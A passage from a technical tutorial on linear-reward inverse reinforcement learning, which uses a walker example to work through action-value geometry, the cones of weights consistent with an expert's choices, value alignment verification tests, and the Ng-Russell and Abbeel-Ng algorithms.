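An optimal expert's value is w·ψ^π for the best policy π, and the best policy depends on w. The optimal action value is therefore a maximum of linear functions:

Q∗(s,a) = max_π w·ψ^π(s,a)

For the walker,

Q∗(start, short cut) = w·(1, 0.5) + max(w·(1, 1), 0)

which is the larger of w·(2, 1.5) and w·(1, 0.5). This is not linear in w. If it were, reversing the sign of both weights would reverse the sign of the value. At (0.7, −0.3) the value is 0.95, but at (−0.7, 0.3) it is −0.55 rather than −0.95, because a walker who dislikes progress would stop in the mud.

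The optimal value is *convex* and *piecewise linear* in w: it consists of flat pieces that bend upwards at creases, where two or more policies tie for best. For example, when the weight on hazard is fixed at −0.3 and the weight on progress, w₁, rises from zero, the long way is the best route at first, and the value of the start is w₁. At w₁ = 0.45 the long way ties with cut-push, and above that the value is 2w₁ − 0.45. The slope rises from 1 to 2 because the best route now covers two units of progress instead of one. On each flat piece, the feature expectations of the best policy give the slope in every direction.

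Convexity means that the average of the optimal values is never below the optimal value at the average weights. This holds because a walker who learns w before choosing a route can expect to do at least as well as one who must choose first. Suppose the weight on progress is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, with hazard still at −0.3. A walker who learns the weight first can choose the best route for it, and expects ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.525. Without that information, the walker can only plan for the average weight, 0.4, at which the best route is worth 0.40.

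If a walker tosses a coin once at the start to choose between two policies, the resulting feature expectations are the average of the two policies' feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng note. The achievable vectors μ(π) therefore fill a convex shape, here the triangle with corners (2, 1.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0). The optimal value measures how far this shape extends in the direction w, which geometers call its support function, and some corner always attains it. Yang (2026) uses this in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* to decide which first actions a planner must keep available before learning the weights. The planner loses no value for any weights exactly when routes that begin with those actions still reach every corner. Closing the long way would remove the corner (1, 0) and, with weights between −1 and 1, reduce the optimal value by up to 0.5.

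Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, look for a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every w. They prove that generalised policy improvement over such a set finds an optimal policy for any new weights. But the set may be huge. Yang points out that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the planning problem, even with a fixed number of features. The optimal value is formally a maximum of linear functions, but we can't expect to list them all in a large problem.

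When testing candidate weights, an analyst can easily confuse w·ψ^{π_E}, the value of an action if the expert's policy is followed afterwards, with Q∗, its value if the best policy for those weights is followed. For example, with w = (0.2, −0.3), taking the short cut and then pushing on as the expert does has value w·ψ^{π_E}(start, short cut) = −0.05. Under these weights it is better to stop in the mud, which gives Q∗(start, short cut) = 0.05. The two values are equal only where the expert's continuation is still optimal under the candidate weights. The analyst can compute ψ^{π_E} once and reuse it for every candidate, but must solve the decision problem again for each one to find Q∗.

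### A smooth version for the softmax expert

The entropy-regularised value has no creases. Because the walker's transitions are deterministic, its value at the start has a simple form:

V(w) = β log[exp(w·(2, 1.5)/β) + exp(w·(1, 0.5)/β) + exp(w·(1, 0)/β)]

At the true weights, this value is 1.85 for β = 1 and 0.96 for β = 0.1, and it approaches the optimal value of 0.95 as the temperature falls.

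Its slope is again a vector of feature expectations, those of the softmax expert. To prove this in general, we differentiate the softmax expert's recursion with respect to w. The derivative of β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β) is the average of the derivatives of Q(s,a), weighted by the softmax probabilities π(a|s). *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses the same fact by writing the expert's policy as the gradient of a smoothed maximum, taken with respect to the action values. Writing ∇Q for the vector of derivatives in w, we get

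∇Q(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') ∇Q(s',a')

This is the recursion for ψ^π, which has only one solution when the horizon is finite or γ is below 1, so ∇Q = ψ^π. For the walker with β = 1, the slope of V(w) is (1.41, 0.75), the average of the three feature totals weighted by how often the walker takes each route. At β = 0.1 it is (1.91, 1.37), close to the optimal walker's (2, 1.5).

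The smooth value is convex for nearly the same reason as the optimal value. It is the maximum, over all policies, of w·μ(π) plus β times the policy's expected total entropy. For each policy, the entropy term does not depend on w, so the sum is a straight line in w that no longer has to pass through the origin. The creases disappear because two different policies can no longer tie for best. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states that entropy is a strictly concave function of the *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Since the expected reward is linear in those visits, the regularised problem has a single best solution.

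The entropy term also makes a softmax expert's Q differ from w·ψ^π. With β = 1, the walker in the mud pushes on 60% of the time, so ψ(start, short cut) = (1.60, 1.10) and w·ψ = 0.79 under the true weights. The short cut's value is 1.46, and the other 0.67 is the entropy bonus in the mud.

### Linear transitions make values linear in the original features

So far the features in the action value have been ψ^π(s,a), which contain the whole future. It would be much more convenient if the immediate features φ(s,a) were enough. They are enough in a linear MDP, where the transition probabilities are also linear in the features:

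p(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·m(s')

Here m(s') is a vector of d numbers for each possible next state. Its entries may be negative, as long as the products are valid probabilities. Jin and colleagues prove that every policy's action value is then linear in φ. With a discount included, the proof takes three lines:

Q^π(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

= w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' φ(s,a)·m(s') V^π(s')

= φ(s,a)·[w + γ Σ_s' V^π(s') m(s')]

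where V^π(s') is the expected total reward from state s' onwards. The bracket does not depend on s or a, so we can call it θ^π and write Q^π(s,a) = θ^π·φ(s,a). It equals the reward weights plus a correction for what comes next.

The walker's first step fits this form with m(mud) = (0, 2) and m(road) = (2, −4). For the short cut, (1, 0.5)·(0, 2) = 1 and (1, 0.5)·(2, −4) = 0, so it leads to the mud for certain. For the long way, the products are 0 and 1. The optimal walker gets 0.40 from the mud onwards and 0.35 from the road, so the first-step coefficients are

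θ = (0.7, −0.3) + 0.40 × (0, 2) + 0.35 × (2, −4) = (1.4, −0.9)

The coefficients θ = (1.4, −0.9) give the right values, since (1, 0.5)·(1.4, −0.9) = 0.95 and (0.5, 0)·(1.4, −0.9) = 0.70. θ minus the reward weights is (0.7, −0.6), which adds the mud's 0.40 to the short cut and the road's 0.35 to the long way. Nothing follows the second step, so its coefficients are the reward weights.

The same proof works for the optimal and entropy-regularised values, because it only requires that the value of the next state doesn't depend on how the expert reached it.

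| Action value | As a function of the weights w | As a function of φ(s,a), in a linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| fixed policy | linear | linear |
| optimal expert | convex, piecewise linear | linear |
| softmax expert | convex, smooth | linear |

With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the reward weights are the table of rewards, whereas the coefficients θ for the optimal walker are the table of action values, (0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0, 0.35). Value coefficients can also be much larger than reward weights. Jin and colleagues bound the length of the value coefficient vector by 2H√d, where H is the horizon, and the length of the reward weight vector by √d.

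### When a linear reward does not give a linear value

The walker's example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption, because with two first steps and two features, some θ will fit any pair of values. Suppose we add a third first step, a path through a field, with features (0.75, 0.25), exactly halfway between those of the short cut and the long way. Its reward is 0.45, also halfway. In a linear MDP, its transitions would have to be halfway too, so it would lead to the mud or the road with equal probability, and its value would be 0.825. If the path instead ends at a locked gate where the walk is over, its value is only 0.45, and no θ fits all three first steps, even though the reward is still linear.

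Linear transitions therefore require actions with similar features to have similar consequences. This is a demanding condition when people chose the features to describe what someone cares about, since two routes can be equally hazardous but lead to different towns. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement "could be strong in practice". In the walker's problem, taking the long way at the start and continuing along the road have the same features, (0.5, 0), but their values are 0.70 and 0.35, so no single θ can produce both values. Jin and colleagues avoid this by allowing separate coefficients at each step.

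Their definition also restricts the features. The probabilities of all next states must add up to 1, so φ(s,a)·Σ_s' m(s') = 1 for every action, and all the feature vectors lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin. Stopping in the mud has features (0, 0), which break this rule. This does no harm here because nothing happens afterwards, and the analyst could fix it by adding a third feature that always equals 1 and has a reward weight of 0.

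Action values generally can't be linear in features that describe only the state. Abbeel and Ng, and Klein and colleagues, use such features, so φ is the same for every action in a state. Any function θ·φ(s) then gives all those actions the same value, and the expert would have no reason to prefer one. The feature expectations ψ^π(s,a) still differ between actions, because different actions lead to different states. The identity Q^π = w·ψ^π holds in all these cases because it does not require linear transitions.

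Values can be linear in φ for particular policies even if the transitions are not linear, but Jin and colleagues prove a near-converse for finite state spaces in which every state has at least two actions with different features. If one step of the Bellman recursion turns every linear function of φ into another linear function of φ, under every policy, then the transitions must be linear. The proof uses a state x and a linear function whose values for two actions in x differ by 1. It compares two policies that differ only in which of these actions they choose in x. After one step of the recursion, the results differ by the probability of reaching x. Both results are linear in φ, so this probability is linear too, and the same holds for every x.

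*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), which deals with imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations, directly assumes that the action value of every policy is a linear combination of known features. A linear MDP satisfies this assumption by the proof above, but the assumption includes no explicit condition on transitions.

### Value parameters are not reward weights

Zhu and colleagues analyse two models of an expert. In their trajectory-based model, the expert chooses a whole trajectory with probability proportional to exp of its total reward, and the parameters are the reward weights. Their action-based model assumes that Q∗(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) and that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)). The analyst then finds the θ that makes the observed actions most probable, without computing any future values. Zhu and colleagues use the same letter for both sets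 of parameters, but for the walker's first step one is (0.7, −0.3) and the other is (1.4, −0.9). Their error bound for the action-based model therefore bounds errors in the value parameters.

The reward follows from the values only by undoing the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) max_a' Q∗(s',a')

For the short cut this gives 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and for the long way 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Solving w·(1, 0.5) = 0.55 and w·(0.5, 0) = 0.35 gives the true weights, (0.7, −0.3). The calculation needs the transition probabilities. An analyst who mixed up the two destinations would subtract 0.35 from the short cut's value and 0.40 from the long way's, and get the weights (0.6, 0). The walker would then appear not to mind hazard, even though every action value was correct.

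Even this assumes that the analyst already has the value parameters. Softmax choices depend only on differences in value between actions in the same state. At the start, the two feature vectors differ by (0.5, 0.5), so the analyst can infer from the walker's first steps that the entries of θ add up to 0.5, but not that they are 1.4 and −0.9.

An analyst who mistook (1.4, −0.9) for the reward weights would still predict cut-push on the familiar ground, but could be wrong about a new choice. Suppose the walker could gain one more unit of progress for two more units of hazard. Under the true weights, this would add 0.1 to the return, so an optimal walker would accept. Under the mistaken weights, it would subtract 0.4, so the analyst would predict a refusal.

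The signs can be wrong as well. For the softmax expert with β = 1, being in the mud is worth 0.91 because of the entropy bonus, and the first-step coefficients become (0.7, −0.3) + 0.91 × (0, 2) + 0.35 × (2, −4) = (1.4, 0.13). The coefficient on hazard is now positive, although the walker dislikes hazard as much as before. Only the hazardous first step leads to a place with a choice of actions, so the bonus raises the coefficient on hazard. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) stress that the same policy can lead to different estimated rewards under different assumptions about how the policy relates to the reward. An analyst who wants to undo the Bellman equation must therefore know whether the expert's version uses the hard maximum or the smoothed one.

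For imitation, it helps that θ contains information about transitions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows this with a family of decision problems that share the same reward. Each problem has X separate starting states, each with one action that leads to a rewarding state and another that leads to a worthless one. The reward identifies the good state but not the action that reaches it, which varies between problems, so even a learner who knows the reward may need a number of interactions proportional to X/ε to come within ε of the expert's return. The expert's Q does identify the action, since it equals 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. An imitator who stays in the same environment can therefore use θ directly without recovering the reward.

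The action-value weights θ equal the reward weights w when nothing follows the action. For example, if a language model gives one response to one prompt and the interaction ends there, the action value is the reward. In longer problems, an analyst can estimate w directly by fitting w·ψ^{π_E}(s,a) to the expert's actions instead of θ·φ(s,a), as Klein and colleagues do with a classifier. However, computing ψ^{π_E} for the actions the expert did not choose still requires knowledge of the transitions.

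## What an optimal expert's choices reveal about the weights

An optimal expert takes an action only if no alternative has a higher value. Since action values are linear in w for a fixed policy, each observed choice gives the analyst linear inequalities in the reward weights. If the expert takes a_E in state s, then for every alternative a

w·(ψ(s,a_E) − ψ(s,a)) ≥ 0

Here ψ is the vector of feature expectations under the expert's policy. The inequality compares an expert who follows that policy throughout with one who takes action a once and then returns to it.

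### Why single deviations are enough

Ng and Russell proved in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that these inequalities, taken over all states and alternatives, are necessary and sufficient for the policy to be optimal. They are necessary because, if one failed, the expert could gain by switching to action a in that state. Sufficiency is less obvious, because it means that an expert who can't gain by changing one choice can't gain by changing several at once.

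We can rule this out by working backwards. Nothing follows the last step, so the inequalities there mean that the expert's last action is the best one. At the step before, the expert's continuation is therefore optimal, so comparing actions by their values under the expert's policy is the same as comparing their optimal values. The same argument applies to each earlier step. If the process never ends, we can instead use the policy improvement theorem, which implies that a policy is optimal if no single deviation improves it.

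Ng and Russell wrote the condition for a table R of rewards that depend only on the state. If a₁ denotes the expert's action in each state, it reads

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives the expert's values, and the difference in front compares the values of the states the two actions lead to. The present reward is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show line by line.

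*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the version for a finite horizon, which covers the walker, and a recipe for every reward that fits:

r(s,a) = V(s) − Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) V(s') − A(s,a)

V(s) can be any number for each state. A(s,a) is zero for the expert's actions and any non-negative number for the others. The walker's five rewards are therefore determined by three numbers that can take any value, one for each state, and two that must be non-negative, one for the long way and one for stopping. If every action had its own reward, demonstrations would rule out very little.

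### The walker's cone

The optimal walker takes the short cut and pushes on, which gives two inequalities.

| State | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in ψ | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short cut (2, 1.5) | long way (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | w₁ + 1.5w₂ ≥ 0 |
| Mud | push on (1, 1) | stop (0, 0) | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 |

Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a line through the origin. The weights that satisfy both inequalities form a cone with its tip at zero, so any positive multiple of consistent weights, or sum of two consistent weight vectors, is also consistent. With ‖w‖₁ = 1, the allowed weights run from (0.6, −0.4) through (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5).

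The weights consistent with the walker's choices cover nearly half of all directions. The analyst can exclude (0.5, −0.5), which describes a walker who dislikes hazard as much as they like progress, but can't tell whether the walker dislikes hazard, ignores it or enjoys it. The analyst can't even determine the sign of the weight on progress.

Observing another thousand days of cut-push would not change the cone, because an optimal expert's choice shows which action is better but not by how much. To learn more from this expert, the analyst has to see different choices. With a softmax expert, the frequencies of the choices also carry information about the size of the gap.

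Some demonstrations are more informative than others. An analyst who first sees the walker in the mud learns only that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example on a grid of six white and grey cells. One demonstration shows that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey's weight is no higher than white's, but the two could still be equal. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the expert takes a detour to avoid the grey cell, gives the same cone as the complete policy.

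Brown and Niekum use these inequalities to find a small set of demonstrations for teaching a task. Each demonstration supplies some of the inequalities, and a greedy algorithm adds demonstrations until it has them all. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picked the demonstrations that most reduced the volume of the cone. That method can stop too early when the expert has two equally good actions and demonstrates both, because the inequalities then hold in both directions and leave a flat slice with no volume. For a walker who alternates between cut-push and long-continue, the slice is a single direction, (0.6, −0.4). With fifteen features, it could still have fourteen dimensions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies the same half-spaces to human learners, on the assumption that people who watch a robot infer its reward weights and then plan with them.

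The inequality at the start relies on knowing what the walker would do on the road, which an optimal walker never visits. The road has only one action here, but if it had several, the analyst could write one inequality for each possible continuation, since the walker's route must be at least as good as all of them.

### Weights that fit too easily

The cone always contains w = 0, which makes every policy optimal. Weights on the cone's edges cause a milder version of this problem, because they make the walker's choice tie with an alternative. Under (0.6, −0.4), cut-push and long-continue both return 0.6. Under (−0.5, 0.5), pushing on and stopping are equally good. These weights are consistent with what the walker did, but an imitator who plans with them may act differently.

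Brown and Niekum state that planning with any weights in the cone loses nothing under the expert's true reward, as long as the weights don't give every state the same reward. The cone's edges are an exception, because routes tie there. An imitator who plans with (0.6, −0.4) and splits evenly between the tied routes averages 0.825 under the walker's true weights, instead of 0.95.

Constant rewards are a problem whenever the features can express them. If the analyst gives the walker a third feature that always equals 1, every route collects two units of it, so its weight can be any number. The cone then contains a whole line of uninformative weights, so it no longer comes to a point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a linear program may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. The paper proposes two further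 constraints. One requires actions that no demonstrator took to be strictly worse, and the other uses information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. Many rewards may still remain, so algorithms also need a rule for picking one vector from the cone.

### When only the zero reward fits

A cone can also be too small, as Lazzati and colleagues illustrate with a one-step problem that has two states, two actions and a single feature. The expert takes the first action in both states. In one state, this action has feature value 1 and the other action has 0, which requires w ≥ 0. In the other state the values are reversed, which requires w ≤ 0, so only w = 0 satisfies both conditions.

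The example is a case of their Proposition 3.1, the earlier result that only the zero reward fits if no hyperplane separates the chosen features from the rejected ones at any step. To apply it, we pool the features from all the states the expert visits at that step.

The conclusion is right for the example, but the condition is too broad. Suppose the expert chooses a feature value of 1 over 0 in one state and 3 over 2 in the other. No threshold separates {1, 3} from {0, 2}, yet w = 1 explains both choices. The proof is wrong to merge the states, because an action only has to beat the alternatives in its own state. Only the differences between chosen and rejected features matter, and here both are 1.

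Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that uses the differences. We can plot each difference ψ(s,a_E) − ψ(s,a) as a point and look at the smallest convex shape that contains them all:

- If the origin is inside the shape, only the zero reward fits.
- If the origin is on its boundary, other rewards fit, but under each of them some rejected action ties with the expert's.
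- If the origin is outside, some reward makes the expert's choices strictly best.

The origin lies outside the convex hull of the walker's two points, (1, 1.5) and (1, 1). When the origin lies on the hull's boundary, a small error in the estimated transitions can put it inside or outside.

With a separate reward for every state, the origin can never be inside, because a constant reward always fits. The collapse to zero therefore results from restricting the features. Even in a linear MDP, the features can express a constant reward at every step that has a successor, since the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. The reward that remains there may be constant instead of zero, which is no more informative.

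I worry more about a missing feature that does not reduce the cone to zero. Suppose the walker comes to a second patch of mud with the same progress and hazard as the first, but stops because there is a bull in the field. The features do not include bulls, so the analyst adds w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 to the earlier inequalities. The only direction left is (−0.5, 0.5), which describes a walker who dislikes progress and enjoys hazard, so the analyst gets a unique answer with both signs wrong.

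In a 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues give an example with S states and one feature, which equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Any weight from 0 to 1 fits an expert who takes the first action in every state, but only 0 fits if the expert takes the second action in just one state. An algorithm that estimates the set of consistent rewards must therefore check the expert's action in all S states, even in a linear MDP.

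Yet with 1,000 equally likely starting states, an expert who departs from the rule in one of them loses only 0.001 under w = 1. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose grading a reward by how much the expert loses under it. In their example, an expert eats a muffin when cake is also available. A reward of 1 for the cake and 0.99 for the muffin is wrong by 0.01, but lowering the muffin's reward to 0 makes the error 1. Both rewards fall outside the half-spaces, which don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Grading does not remove the degenerate solutions, because the expert loses nothing under zero weights.

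### Choices in further tasks

The same person acting in a different environment adds new inequalities to the same cone. Suppose the analyst also sees the walker take the long way in the rain, when pushing on has features (0.2, 1). The long way's total, (1, 0), must be at least as good as cut-stop's (1, 0.5) and cut-push's (1.2, 1.5), so

w₂ ≤ 0 and 0.2w₁ + 1.5w₂ ≤ 0

The walker's choices on dry days showed that the weight on progress is at least 1.5 times the penalty on hazard. The choice on the rainy day shows that it is at most 7.5 times the penalty. With ‖w‖₁ = 1, the allowed weights range from (0.6, −0.4) to (0.88, −0.12), which includes the true weights (0.7, −0.3). The rainy-day choice settles both signs and rules out the mistaken weights (1, 0), which no number of dry days could do.

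*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this situation in general. A person has the same unknown weights w∗ in every task, and each task adds its own known reward. For a driver, w∗ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other cars, while the task adds a reward for parking.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the weights by binary search. Amin and colleagues give each state its own reward between −1 and 1. In each state, the person can either stay permanently or move to a reference state with reward zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the person stays, which shows whether the person's own reward is above or below a threshold. Each task halves the range for every state at once, so ten tasks locate every reward to within 0.001. Because the learner knows the size of the bonus, it can also recover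 the scale of the rewards, which ordinary demonstrations don't reveal. A walker whose weight on hazard is −0.3 would accept one more unit of hazard for a bonus of 0.31, but a walker with weights ten times as large would refuse.

Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks, so it is not guaranteed to find the weights. If every task is the same, it learns nothing more after the first demonstration, but it can copy that demonstration and make no further mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes. In each task the learner proposes a policy, and it makes a mistake if the policy's return is more than ε below the best possible. After a mistake, the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

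Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains w∗ and plans as though its centre c were the true weights. Let x be the feature expectations of the learner's policy, x∗ those of the person's, and R the weights of the task's own reward. After a mistake,

(w∗ + R)·(x∗ − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x∗ − x) ≤ 0

The second line holds because the learner's policy was the best one for c. Subtracting it from the first gives (w∗ − c)·(x∗ − x) > ε, so w∗ lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre. The algorithm keeps that half and encloses it in the smallest possible new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove weights within ε/2 of w∗ in every coordinate, so the volume can't shrink forever. Comparing the first and last volumes gives

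number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

The bound is 48 mistakes for two features and about 2,400 for fifteen when weights are between −1 and 1, feature expectations are scaled to a 1-norm of at most 1, and ε = 0.1. It does not depend on the number of tasks or states. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so theirs may make roughly d times as many as necessary.

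These bounds assume that the person reveals the feature expectations of a whole policy. If the person shows only single trajectories, the algorithm must average over a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε². Each demonstration must also start from the state where the learner went wrong, because one that starts from the beginning might never reach that state.

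The mistake bound is a guarantee about imitation across tasks. If the tasks never test some direction of w, a learner can stop making mistakes while its centre is still far from w∗. Amin and colleagues guarantee that every weight is within ε of its true value only if no possible task could cause another mistake.

### Testing whether a robot shares a person's weights

The half-spaces are also useful to someone who already knows the right weights and wants to check another agent's. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a driving test because it is a short set of questions that any robot can take. They call a robot aligned with a person in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward. The robot must be rational, meaning it acts optimally for some weights w′ of its own, and it must use the same features as the person.

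The person's cone includes zero and the edges, so Brown and colleagues test w′ with strict inequalities, which exclude both. They compute ψ under the person's optimal policy, subtract the vector for each inferior action from the vector for each best action in the same state, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix Δ. The robot passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive. For the walker on dry ground, the rows are (1, 1.5) and (1, 1). A robot with weights (0.6, −0.4) scores 0 on the first row and fails, while a robot with weights (1, 0) scores 1 on both and passes.

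The proof that passing the test implies alignment has a gap when the person has tied best actions. Suppose the person never goes to a certain bog but, once there, would be indifferent between resting and wading on, and the test computes ψ as though they would rest. A robot whose weights strongly favor wading can pass every row of the test and still leave the person's best route to go to the bog. The proof works if the person has a single best action in every state.

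The tester can solve for the robot's weights without seeing w′ directly, by asking k well-chosen questions about its rewards, where k is the number of features. Questions about its action values also work, but the tester needs up to k(m + 1) of them, where m is the largest number of states that can follow an action. The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. The walker's test then consists of two comparisons, cut-push with long-continue and cut-push with cut-stop.

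If the tester can only watch the robot's actions and can't assume that it is rational, no finite test is conclusive, because a robot that acts at random may happen to give all the right answers. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which states to ask about. On random grids, tests that used the robot's weights or its preferences between trajectories made no errors. The most accurate test that used only actions asked about states along the trajectories that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm selects, and it was nearly perfect. Asking about every state where the best action was much better than the average one took far more questions, many of them redundant.

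They also built tests for a driving simulator from preferences between trajectories, without giving the test generator the tester's weights. When the preferences were simulated from a known reward, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, distilled from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The perfect scores show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the pilot is the better guide to its accuracy with people.

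A pass applies only to the environment tested. The robot with weights (1, 0) passes on dry ground, but in the rain it would keep going through the mud where the walker would stop. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the rows from every environment that matters. The rainy mud adds the row (−0.2, −1), on which this robot scores −0.2 and fails. Brown and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, if the tester can design the environments and see the robot's whole policy in each. Learning the weights takes more environments as the required precision increases, because a learner has to search for values that the tester already knows.

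## Algorithms that choose weights for an optimal expert

An optimal expert's choices are consistent with a cone of weight vectors, so an algorithm that returns only one needs an additional rule to choose it. The early algorithms favour weights under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. They reproduce the expert's behaviour well, but a wide margin is weak evidence that the chosen weights match the expert's true weights.

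### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell proposed the first such rule. If the analyst knows the expert's whole policy, the margin in a state is the value of the expert's action minus the value of the best action the expert rejected. Their programme looks for the reward R that maximises

Σ_s (margin in state s) − λ‖R‖₁

under two conditions: no margin is negative, and no reward exceeds a limit R_max in absolute value. The penalty λ‖R‖₁ favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that a simple explanation is better. The limit only sets the scale of the reward. Since the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, add up the margins over all the rejected actions instead, because the original version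 may fail when several policies are optimal.

For the walker, we can write the programme in terms of the two weights. The margins are w₁ + 1.5w₂ at the start and w₁ + w₂ in the mud, so the objective is

2w₁ + 2.5w₂ − λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

with each weight between −1 and 1. If λ is below 2, the best weights are (1, 1). Between 2 and 2.5 they are (0, 1), and above 2.5 they are (0, 0). No value of λ makes the weight on hazard negative. The walker's route has more progress and more hazard than the alternatives, so rewarding both widens the margins.

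Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a formula for the value of the penalty λ above which the recovered reward is zero. They suggest setting λ just below this value, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the expert's behavior. For the walker, this would be (0, 1), a reward for hazard alone.

In another test, on a 16 by 16 grid with some random movement, the programme took 1.65 seconds. The best policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The reward itself was less accurate. Its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional.

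When an expert pursues one subgoal after another, the zero reward can be the only one that satisfies the conditions the demonstrations place on the reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker therefore split the demonstrations wherever the subgoal changes and estimate a separate reward for each part, using only the states the expert visited in that part.

When the analyst has trajectories instead of a complete policy, Ng and Russell compare the expert with a growing list of other policies. As Choi and Kim restate the method, it chooses weights between −1 and 1 that maximise

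Σ_π p(w·μ_E − w·μ(π))

Here μ_E is the expert's feature expectations, and the sum runs over the policies on the list. The function p(x) equals x when the expert scores better than the policy and 2x when the expert scores worse, so any margin by which a policy beats the expert counts double. Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

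If the list starts with the long way, the first weights for the walker are (1, 1). The best route under them is cut-push, so the search ends. A linear programme has a solution at a corner of the region it searches, so the weights tend to be exactly 1 or −1 unless they make some listed policy tie with the expert. Such weights give little information about how the expert trades one feature off against another.

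### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but used it to find a policy instead of a reward. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrated trajectories.
2. Put any policy on the list and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
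4. If t is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise solve the forward problem: find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

Step 3 is the same calculation as fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only μ_E, and the other contains the listed policies' feature expectations. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that a mixture of the listed policies can reach, and w points from that point towards μ_E.

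When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies it has found therefore lies within ε of the expert, and a small quadratic programme finds that mixture. The imitator draws one policy at random from the mixture at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout. With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is enough. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies found and choose one, since for every admissible w at least one of them comes within ε of the expert's return.

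Matching the feature expectations is enough because the return depends on nothing else. If the imitator's policy π̃ satisfies ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, then for every w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε

The first line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The true weights w∗ are among these w, so the imitator comes within ε of the expert's true return even though w∗ is unknown. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

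Abbeel and Ng also give a *projection* variant, which needs no optimisation software in step 3. It tracks a single point μ̄, which starts at the starting policy's feature expectations, and uses w = μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. After solving the forward problem, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

### A perfect imitation with the wrong weights

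Suppose the demonstrations come from the optimal walker and the algorithm starts from the long way. The walker's feature total is (2, 1.5) and the long way's is (1, 0), so the first weights point along (1, 1.5), or (0.55, 0.83) when scaled to length 1. Under these weights, cut-push returns 2.36, cut-stop 0.97 and long-continue 0.55. Solving the forward problem therefore gives cut-push, and the distance to the expert drops to zero. The algorithm stops after solving one forward problem, but its weight on hazard is 0.83, while the true weight is −0.3.

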